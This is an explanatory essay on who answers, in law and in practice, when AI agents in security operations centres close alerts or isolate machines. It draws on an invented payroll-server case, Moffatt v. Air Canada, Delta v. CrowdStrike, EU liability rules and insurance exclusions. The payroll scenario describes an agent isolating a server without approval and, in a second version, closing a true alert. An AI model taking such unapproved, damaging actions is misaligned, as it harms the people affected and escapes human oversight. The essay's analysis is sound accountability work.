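# Who is responsible when an AI analysis drives a cybersecurity incident response, and what record must exist to show it

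## What does an AI decide between a security alert and the response?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. It works from telemetry, the logs and sensor data those systems produce. Detection software compares the telemetry with known signs of attack, or with what is normal for a given machine or user, and raises an alert when it finds a match or something unusual. Someone must then decide whether the alert signals an attack and, if it does, whether to disconnect a machine, lock an account or leave the systems running while the investigation continues. AI systems now make part of that decision in many SOCs, and in some they also carry out the response.

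Alert volume is the main reason for giving these decisions to an AI. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day. Two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. Without an AI, those alerts would get no verdict. Attackers have also become faster. Microsoft (2026) compared a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days a year earlier with similar recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Microsoft sells defences against such attacks, and two campaigns are too few to establish a trend, but 85 minutes leaves little time for a person to wake up, log in and investigate.

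### How far AI has spread

In a survey of SOC staff by SANS Institute, a security training company, 79% of 444 respondents reported using AI or machine-learning tools (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Of all respondents, only 36% have made the tools a defined part of how the SOC works, while 43% use them outside any defined workflow. The question covers all kinds of machine learning, which security products contained long before chatbots, so the 79% figure does not show how many SOCs have an AI agent that closes alerts or isolates machines.

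The 43% matter for accountability because an analyst who asks a chatbot about a log entry and acts on the answer has let an AI shape the decision, yet the case file may show only the analyst's name. Crowley worries that analysts will produce results they cannot validate. The most common approach to AI tooling is to use a vendor's product without customising it (38%), while 31% adapt existing tools and 20% build their own. For the largest group, then, the vendor's defaults largely determine what the AI may do.

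In a separate SANS survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, and two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misled them at least once.

### From telemetry to the final report

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates events from incidents. An event is anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An incident, under the federal law definition the report uses, is an occurrence that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policy. A technician and a thief can type the same command with the same password, and the telemetry may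 look identical. The thief's command is an incident because the thief had no right to run it, but proof of the technician's right is often in a contract, a maintenance calendar or someone's memory.

Detection turns telemetry into alerts. Some intrusion-detection tools match traffic against signatures of known attacks, and others model normal behaviour and flag departures from it (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*). In Crowley's survey, the most common triggers for a response were alerts from security software on individual machines (86%), automated alerts from the central log system (78%) and reports from users (77%). Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use software to filter events down to a subset that people can handle. Much of the telemetry is therefore filtered out before any person or language model sees it.

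Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or pass it on for investigation. Traditionally, the most junior analysts, known as Tier 1, make this decision. AI agents now handle triage from start to finish for some kinds of alert. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent starts when a new alert arrives, assigns the alert to itself, examines the evidence and gives a verdict. It closes the alert if it judges it a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst to investigate if it judges the activity malicious. It writes an explanation in either case. The agent is generally available for emails that users report as suspicious, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts.

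An analyst reviews alerts that the AI labels malicious and may overturn the verdict, but alerts it labels harmless get no further review unless someone goes back to look.

A true positive is a real attack judged to be an attack, and a false positive is harmless activity judged to be an attack. A false negative, or missed attack, is a real attack judged harmless. These terms can apply to any judgement, whether the detection software's or an AI's. When Microsoft's agent labels an alert a "false positive", it is overruling the detection software that raised the alert, and if the agent is wrong, the result is a missed attack. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to tune their monitoring until both kinds of error reach "acceptable levels". More sensitive settings usually catch more attacks but raise more false positives, so somebody in the organisation has to decide how many missed attacks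 and false positives to accept.

Investigation establishes what happened, in what order, on which machines and through what weakness. More experienced analysts (Tier 2 and above) investigate and also judge how far the intrusion has spread, which Nelson and colleagues count among the hardest parts of incident response. AI products increasingly give these analysts a finished case file, so they start from the AI's conclusion. For example, the agent that the security firm Inspira Enterprise sells on Microsoft's marketplace produces a verdict, a confidence score, its reasoning, the critical evidence, a timeline of the attack and recommended actions.

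Containment limits the attack, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Microsoft's "automatic attack disruption" does this without human approval. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and cuts them off. It uses several kinds of model, including decision trees, graph models, neural networks and small language models, so an action does not necessarily come from a single model that wrote out its reasons. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a rival product that automatically contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts.

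In Microsoft's timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, two detection engines fired at 09:23:20, the system decided on isolation at 09:25:02, and the machine was off the network at 09:25:28. The decision took 102 seconds and carrying it out took 26, with no analyst acting in between. Microsoft picked this example, which was a success. Microsoft also states that it keeps confidence for containment actions at 99% or higher. By confidence it means precision, the share of cases flagged as attacks that really are attacks. At exactly 99%, one action in a hundred would hit something harmless, and precision doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

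Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic containment, and recommend that incident handlers always be able to choose and perform containment by hand.

During recovery, people restore data from clean backups, change passwords, check that the restored machines are sound and confirm with their owners that they work. The software mostly acts only when people tell it to. In Microsoft's product, an analyst opens the incident, selects the contained account or device and releases it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. However, iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that automatic isolation of a device ends automatically after a set time. This limits the damage from a mistaken isolation, but it would also reconnect a compromised device that nobody had cleaned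 yet.

The last step is an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned. Nelson and colleagues also want a record of what investigators did during the incident, with its integrity and origin preserved. Habibzadeh and colleagues list regulatory reporting among the routine tasks that language models can automate, so a single system could judge the alert, take the action and draft the account of both.

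### Three levels of autonomy

An AI system can advise, leaving a person to decide and act. It can prepare a response and carry it out once someone approves. Or it can act alone, in which case people learn of the action afterwards and may reverse it.

The level depends on the action, so one product can work at several levels. Microsoft's triage agent acts alone when it closes an alert and only advises when it reports an attack. Administrators of Microsoft's product choose for each group of devices whether remediation runs automatically or needs approval. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption still runs without manual approval under the middle setting, "Semi", although the name suggests the second level. To exempt a group of devices from attack disruption, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages. An investigator therefore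 can't tell from the setting's name whether a person approved an isolation.

Vendors' advice has been more cautious than their products might suggest. Security Boulevard's *AI-Powered Security Operations* describes a Microsoft security event where the company advised that agents should "start with read, triage, analyze, and then graduate to act". At the same event, its engineers confirmed that Microsoft's attack disruption feature could already disable an account or a device within seconds.

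### The payroll server

In an invented case, an AI agent in a company's security operations center reads an alert at 02:10 on a Saturday about an unusual remote command on the payroll server. It concludes that someone has stolen the credentials used to run the command and isolates the server from the network. Nobody approves this, because the company has allowed the agent to act alone. The command was a contractor's maintenance job. The payroll run fails, and 4,000 people are paid late.

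In the opposite case, the same agent reads the same alert, mistakes the command for routine maintenance and closes the alert. This time the credentials are stolen, and the intruder stays on the server.

The alert is accurate in both versions because the command was unusual. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor remote maintenance by outside providers, so an alert on a contractor's job may show that the monitoring is working. The error is in the verdict. Knowing whether this contractor had permission to run this command at this hour would have corrected it, but that information may not have been in the telemetry.

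An AI agent that can take a payroll server off the network goes further than Microsoft's product, which supports automatic isolation only on workstations. For critical assets, Microsoft describes narrower blocking, meant to stop an attack from spreading while avoiding lost productivity. A company whose agent can isolate the server has either bought a more aggressive product or widened the agent's permissions itself. A company needs to do much less to have an agent that closes alerts on its own, because that is a triage agent's ordinary job.

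A lower level of autonomy would also have helped more with the server isolation than with the closed alert. If the agent had only recommended isolation, an analyst might have called the contractor and left the server running. But a recommendation to close the alert would have been one of a great many, and a tired analyst could easily have agreed with it.

### Who the responsible parties might be

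"Responsible" can mean three things here. In the causal sense, anything that helped bring about the harm is responsible for it, including the agent's verdict, the hour the contractor chose, and the decision to let an agent isolate servers. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it, whether or not the law imposes a penalty. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. The three can fall on different parties. The agent helped cause the late wages, but it cannot answer to the employees or compensate them. A board may have to account for an outage that none of its members helped cause.

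A Security Boulevard writer asked Microsoft who owns an AI agent's decision to disable a user or device. Microsoft could show how its system links each inferred relationship back to raw logs, which the writer accepted as traceability but not as an answer about accountability. The article also suggests that automatic action moves liability from the human operator to the algorithm. That cannot be right as it stands, because an algorithm has no assets with which to pay damages. If the operator is no longer liable, some other person or organisation must be.

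In the payroll case, the first three candidates belong to the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own security work.

- The analyst on shift or on call, who may see the verdict before it takes effect, afterwards, or not until Monday.
- The head of security, who typically chooses the product, sets its level of autonomy and decides which machines it may not touch.
- The board and senior management. Nelson and colleagues note that leadership oversees and funds incident response and may reserve high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service, for its own decision.
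- The outsourced security provider, if there is one. Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that SOCs most often outsource, frequently for cover outside office hours, so at 02:10 on a Saturday the agent may well be running under a provider's supervision.
- The vendor, which builds the security product, sets its defaults and publishes figures for its accuracy.
- The model developer, which trained the underlying model and may know nothing of this use. Sometimes it is the same company as the vendor.

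The contractor, who knew about the job, and the payroll department, which knew when the wages were due, also have relevant information. Nelson and colleagues say that a contract with a provider should define each party's responsibilities, including the provider's authority to act for the organisation and any limits on operational decisions such as "immediately deactivating certain services". If a provider was running the agent that night, that clause would show whether the provider was allowed to take the payroll server down.

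## Who answers in law when the response does harm?

The 4,000 employees in the payroll case can claim against their employer. It promised to pay them on a certain day, and most countries' employment law also requires employers to pay on time. The employees usually don't have to prove that anyone was careless, or even know that an AI agent isolated the server. It is much less clear whether the employer can recover its own costs from the outsourced provider, the vendor or anyone else. That depends mostly on the contracts, which tend to leave the loss with the employer.

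### Why the AI cannot be liable

A court can order only a legal person to pay damages. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and appear in court. An AI system is neither, so a judgment against the payroll agent would not require anyone to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, a small-claims body, held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said it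 would make the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as quoted by the Canadian law firm Lerners. It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, for which the airline was responsible.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed him a duty of care, its chatbot made a false statement, and he relied on that statement and lost money. According to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024), the airline was negligent because it did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the damages came to $650.88.

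Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decision. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for their pre-programmed tools. That earlier law is a stronger reason to expect other courts to reach the same result than the tribunal's authority is.

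The payroll case differs from Moffatt's because the employees never read or relied on anything the agent wrote. A misrepresentation claim fits better when an AI only advises. If an analyst closes the alert because a vendor's product wrongly labeled it harmless, the company has relied on a false statement and might have a claim against the vendor, although the contract probably disclaims the accuracy of the product's output.

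### Claims against each party

Negligence is the usual basis for a claim between parties who have no contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

The employer whose payroll server was isolated could easily lose a negligence claim against the vendor, even if the agent was badly built, because its losses are purely financial. The server still works and its data are intact, but the employer has lost money on overtime, bank charges and perhaps penalties for late wages. In many US states, the economic loss rule prevents a company from using a negligence claim to recover purely financial losses that its contract should deal with. English law is also reluctant to compensate financial loss without injury or damage to property.

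The company might do better in the opposite case, where the agent closes the alert and the intruder stays, encrypts the payroll data and demands a ransom. *Negligence* (2026) describes a ransomware lawsuit in which the judge held that the complete loss of a company's electronic data was tangible enough to count as property damage, so the economic loss rule did not block the company's negligence claims. The company, Cavalry, had lost its data only temporarily, so an employer with an isolated server might try the same argument, but it would have lost access to the data on only one machine, for a weekend.

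Causation is harder to prove when an AI agent misses an attack than when it disrupts a healthy system. If the agent isolates a healthy server, the log shows the isolation and the payroll run that failed a few hours later. But if the agent closes an alert about a real attack, a criminal does the damage, and the claimant has to show that a correct verdict would have led someone to stop the criminal in time.

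A claimant is unlikely to sue the analyst on shift. Employers in the US and England normally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause in the course of their work, and an analyst could rarely afford to compensate a company for a failed payroll run. If the agent acted without approval, the analyst may have made no decision. A claimant would look at the company's own decisions: who allowed the agent to isolate servers, whether anyone gave it details of planned maintenance, and whether someone could reverse the isolation on a Saturday night. Whether an analyst who approved the action is morally to blame is a separate question.

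The head of security made several of those decisions on the company's behalf, so an outsider would normally sue the company. The company can still discipline or dismiss the head of security. Personal liability becomes more likely if the head of security lies about what happened.

The outsourced provider owes whatever it promised in its contract, and usually also reasonable care and skill. An employer could argue that a competent provider would have called before taking down a payroll server. The contractor who ran the maintenance job may also be in breach if their contract required notice of work outside office hours.

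The vendor faces contract claims from its customer and, in some circumstances, claims for a defective product. US product liability law mainly compensates injury and property damage, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The model developer is harder to sue because it usually has no contract with the employer. The employer would need to establish a duty of care and then overcome the economic loss rule. The employer would also have to show that the fault lay in the model and not in the instructions, tools and telemetry that the vendor supplied.

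Employees could bring a different claim if the intruder copied their bank details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that harmed them by breaching it. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. An employer that let an AI close alerts would need evidence that this was a reasonable way to protect the data.

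### What vendors' contracts leave with the customer

A business contract for security software typically limits the vendor's liability in two ways. A cap sets the most the vendor will pay, often about a year's fees. An exclusion of consequential damages prevents the customer from recovering losses that follow indirectly from the failure, such as lost revenue. The payroll company's yearly fee for the software may be small compared with the cost of 4,000 late payments, and the vendor would argue that most of that cost is consequential.

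The British telecoms company BT directly addresses automatic containment in its terms for a service that runs CrowdStrike's Falcon security software for customers. Each customer signs a policy document listing the devices on which BT may act automatically. BT accepts no responsibility for the impact of an automatic action on a device that the customer had not told it to exclude. If the payroll company had bought this service and forgotten to exclude the payroll server, it would have agreed in advance to bear the loss.

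The customer must also repair a quarantined device and confirm the repair to BT before BT releases the device. After a false positive there is nothing to repair, but somebody still has to discover that and tell BT. At 02:10 on a Saturday, the server could stay offline because nobody at the company is available to answer.

In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion of liability in a supplier's standard terms, but judges have been reluctant to do so for large companies that could have negotiated.

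Vendors also tell customers to check the AI's output. In documentation for a preview release of its Security Copilot agents, Microsoft tells customers to review an agent's decision-making before acting on its outputs. This guidance isn't a contract clause, but a vendor could use it to argue that a customer had ignored a warning. Customers can follow the advice when an agent recommends a response, but not when software acts before anyone can review its decision, as Microsoft's attack disruption did at QNET when it isolated a machine within about two minutes.

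Microsoft states in a description of the same product family that agents may perform limited actions "within configured permissions", which require approval from a user or administrator. This can mean that someone approves every action, or that an administrator approves the permissions once. In a dispute over the payroll server, the customer would argue for the first reading and the vendor for the second, so a careful buyer would have the contract specify which actions need a person's approval each time.

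Some terms also move liability from the vendor to the customer. Microsoft's terms for online services define "High-Risk Use" as use where a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. A version from early 2025 requires the customer to defend Microsoft against claims arising from such use and to cover the resulting damages and legal fees, even for claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently. The contract's liability limits do not apply to this obligation. The obligation is unlikely to cover a late payroll, but a hospital whose security agent isolated a system that nurses use to check drug doses might well have to reimburse Microsoft for a patient's claim.

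Human advice can come with similar limits. Microsoft promises professional conduct from its consultants, but since August 2026 it has given no warranty on what they produce, including their advice, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Customers have to decide whether to rely on that advice. A company that paid Microsoft consultants to check an AI's analysis might therefore have no one to compensate it if the consultants were wrong too.

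CrowdStrike typically warrants that its cloud services will perform in line with general industry standards and materially in accordance with its online help documentation, according to its report to investors for the quarter ending 30 April (CrowdStrike, 2026). Customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, also get a limited warranty covering certain costs if they suffer a breach, and CrowdStrike has bought insurance against those payments. It has had no material costs from any of these obligations. The breach warranty might pay something after a missed attack, but it would pay nothing for the isolated payroll server because there was no breach.

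A customer may be able to get around a liability cap by proving fraud, for example that it signed because the vendor knowingly lied about its AI's accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a 2026 Delaware decision that a company can be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product. That case concerned investors. A security customer would still have to prove that the vendor knew its claim was false, and an accuracy figure that turned out to be too optimistic would not be enough.

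### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest litigated case is about a software update. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file for its Falcon security software, and more than 8 million Windows computers crashed. Generative AI was not involved, but the software acted automatically on customers' computers, took them out of service and left the customers with the losses, much as the payroll agent did.

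Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights because of a computer outage. It put its costs and lost revenue at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel (Stempel, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). In October 2024 the airline sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court. Its complaint (Delta Air Lines, 2024) has nine counts, including breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and product liability, the last of which Delta later withdrew.

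In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of the case but let Delta pursue its claims of gross negligence, computer trespass and breach of contract. CrowdStrike had not asked the court to dismiss the contract claim, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims*. Reports conflict on the fraud claim. Stempel reported that Delta could pursue a narrower version, about a promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into its computers. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reported that the judge had dismissed the fraud claims outright. But it quotes her as saying that the claim was "more limited than the claim Delta has alleged", and that Delta could not rely on statements made before the parties signed their contract in June 2022. Those words fit Stempel's account better.

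The court ruled only on whether Delta had alleged enough to proceed. Georgia courts dismiss a claim at that stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed, so a claim's survival is weak evidence that CrowdStrike will lose.

Gross negligence is a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence, and courts in many US states will not let a contract protect a supplier from it. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer first. That argument would be harder to make about an AI agent's wrong verdict. The faulty file crashed machines consistently, but an agent might handle a thousand maintenance jobs correctly and misjudge the next, and everyone involved knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. The payroll company would have a stronger case if it could show that the vendor had released a new version without testing it, or had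 known that the agent confused maintenance with intrusions and done nothing.

In its trespass claim, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike entered its computers without authorisation because Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. A customer could try a similar claim if it had required a person to approve isolation and the vendor's agent went ahead without that approval. Both sides would then need to know how the customer had configured the product at the time, and the current settings would not show this if someone had changed them since.

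Even if Delta wins, it may receive little. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike's 2022 contract with Delta limits liability and excludes consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer says the company would owe at most "single-digit millions", which is no more than 2% of the $500 million Delta says it lost. The judge rejected Delta's general arguments against applying the economic loss rule, calling both companies "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have written a different contract.

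CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blame Delta for the length of its outage. They point to outdated systems and offers of help that Delta refused, while American and United were almost back to normal within three days. A vendor sued over the payroll server would similarly ask why the company had no other way to pay its staff, or why nobody reconnected the server before the payroll run.

CrowdStrike reported that Delta's case was still in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, in spring 2026. The company told investors that it could not estimate its possible losses from the proceedings over the outage. Its expenses for the outage and related matters totalled about $196 million after insurance over the two financial years reported in its *Commitments and Contingencies* and the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026. A contract that caps what one customer can recover does not limit what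 the vendor spends on lawyers, investigations and its response to the failure.

Delta's passengers had more success against the airline than against CrowdStrike. A federal court in Texas dismissed their claims against CrowdStrike because federal airline law overrides them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025), and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. A judge in Atlanta let five of nine plaintiffs sue Delta for breach of contract over refunds, and let others claim for delayed and cancelled flights under the Montreal Convention, an air travel treaty, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). Caulder's *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he let passengers revive some claims he had dismissed.

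The law that protected CrowdStrike from passengers' claims is specific to the airline industry, so employees in the payroll case would not face that obstacle if they sued the security vendor. They would still have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, whereas their employer owes them wages under a contract.

None of these lawsuits involves an AI agent that isolated the wrong machine or closed a true alert. Businesses often settle such disputes privately or take them to arbitration, so this kind of harm could occur without leading to a court judgment. The industry has not agreed on who should answer for it. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (September 2026) argued that companies using AI agents need a new accountability model that settles, among other things, who can stop an agent and who pays when it goes wrong.

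### Security chiefs and directors

Two US cases have made security chiefs worry about personal liability. Both concerned what a chief told outsiders about security.

In *United States v. Sullivan*, prosecutors charged Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, over his handling of a 2016 breach that exposed data on about 57 million people. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan did not tell it about the new one. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of concealing a serious crime. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an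 appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Both offences require knowledge, so a security chief who honestly believed an AI's verdict that nothing had happened would not be guilty of either merely because the verdict was wrong. The risk begins when the chief learns that it was wrong. If the AI judged the activity benign on Saturday and investigators find the intruder on the payroll server on Tuesday, the chief can't keep showing a regulator the Saturday verdict as though it were still valid. It would therefore matter when each person learned of the error.

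*SEC v. SolarWinds* tested a different theory. Hackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software and used it to reach the company's customers, including US government agencies. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It alleged that they had defrauded investors by overstating the company's security, and that the company's internal controls were inadequate. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about internal controls and the company's disclosures after the attack, but allowed fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

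Because the SEC dropped the case, no court decided whether Brown had committed fraud. The 2024 ruling still shows which statements can lead to a fraud claim. A security chief does not defraud investors by relying on an AI in good faith, but would come much closer to the conduct the SEC alleged by publishing a claim that experts review every alert while knowing that an agent closes most of them alone.

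Directors and senior officers owe duties to the company itself. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders who sue over poor oversight must show bad faith, for example that directors set up no reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed such a suit against SolarWinds' directors. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight. An oversight suit would be hard to win against a board that approved an AI agent after discussing its error rate, even if the agent later took down payroll. It would be easier to win against a board that had read several reports of the agent isolating systems by mistake and done nothing.

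CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued over the 2024 outage, some for securities fraud and others on the company's behalf against its officers and directors. By mid-April 2026 all of these suits had ended without a judgment against anyone. Courts had paused most of the suits against officers until the securities case failed, so those suits offer little guidance on officers' legal duties. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity puts duties directly on management.

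### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

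Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A developer whose model forms part of a security product can be liable as the maker of a defective component. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability under the directive by contract, so the caps and disclaimers that protect a vendor from its customer would not bind an injured person.

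The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically very complex cases, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if they would be excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

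Those rules could matter a great deal after a mistaken AI verdict, because an injured person has no access to the model, its instructions or its logs. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. A vendor that never stored the telemetry its agent read cannot disclose it, and the claimant would probably have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

The directive protects only natural persons, so the payroll company cannot use it. The employees qualify as natural persons, but their late wages are pure financial loss, which the directive does not compensate. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because an agent isolated a hospital system might have a claim, and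 so might an employee if an agent destroyed family photographs on their private laptop.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second, further-reaching law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Companies could have used it too, wherever national law compensated their kind of loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European company in the payroll case therefore depends on its contracts and national law.

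### Whether insurance pays

Because the deployer bears so much of the loss, its own insurance matters. A general liability policy covers claims by others for injury or property damage, but it often excludes losses of electronic data. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had the option to add standard generative AI exclusions published by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts model wording for the industry. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.

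The form defines generative AI by its ability to create content or responses after training on data. That definition would cover an agent that writes out a verdict, but probably not a decision tree that only sorts machines into "compromised" and "clean". Microsoft's attack disruption combines both kinds of model, so an insurer and its customer could argue over which kind caused the isolation.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors, and the management of employee benefit plans. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, generative or not. A company with that clause in its directors' policy might have no cover for a shareholder suit accusing the board of letting an agent run unsupervised.

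The payroll company would more naturally claim on its cyber insurance policy. Many such policies cover losses when an attack interrupts business, and some also cover system failures or a deliberate shutdown to contain an attack. The mistaken isolation doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because there was no attack and the security software worked as configured. Whether the policy pays could depend on a definition whose drafters had a human decision in mind. After the missed attack, the company could at least base its claim on a real intrusion.

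A loss caused by security software can be hard to recover even without an AI clause. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois it owes nothing for the airline's losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The insurer argues that other parties have already compensated United in full.

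## Does a person's approval make that person responsible?

Many security teams settle responsibility by having a person approve what the AI proposes, so that whoever approves an action is responsible for it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) state in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC) must close the ticket and bear responsibility for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations. The practitioners who posted overwhelmingly rejected a fully autonomous SOC and expected accountability to stay with people.

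Practitioners don't agree on who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). One head of security asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security or the vendor would be responsible, and had no answer.

In the payroll case, nobody approved the isolation. Suppose instead that the company required approval, and the log names the analyst on shift as the person who clicked "approve" at 02:12. The employer would still normally pay for the analyst's mistake, but the analyst could lose their job over it. Whether that would be fair depends on what the analyst could have done before clicking.

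### What a fair approval requires

The approver needs to know what the action will do and what would make it wrong. The analyst may recognise the payroll server without knowing that the payroll run starts in a few hours. The contractor's permission may be in a maintenance calendar that the security team can't open.

The approver also needs time to check and the authority to refuse. An analyst may formally have that authority but be unable to use it in practice, for example if the manager judges analysts by how many requests they close, or if refusals require a written reason and approvals don't.

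Finally, the analyst must have a real chance of noticing the error, which means that some information available to them must look different when the verdict is wrong. If the AI's summary reads "unusual remote command, credentials probably stolen" and leaves out the contractor's name, the screen looks the same whether the verdict is right or wrong.

An analyst who met all these conditions, saw the contractor's booking and approved the isolation anyway deserves blame. One who couldn't check could still have said so and called someone. But if the employer expects hundreds of approvals in a shift and provides nobody to call, it has effectively decided that most will go unchecked.

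### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We hold people responsible for a machine when they can control it, which means they know how it will behave and can choose to act differently. An ordinary machine follows its manufacturer's specification, so an accident usually comes from a bad specification or from misuse. A learning machine follows rules that no person wrote and that may change while it operates. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so Matthias thought it unjust to blame either. He concluded that society must stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

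The payroll agent probably doesn't keep learning after deployment, but nobody wrote a rule that an unusual command at 02:10 on a Saturday means stolen credentials. Neither the vendor's engineers nor the analyst could have predicted this verdict.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light misled operators into thinking that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors,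 and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

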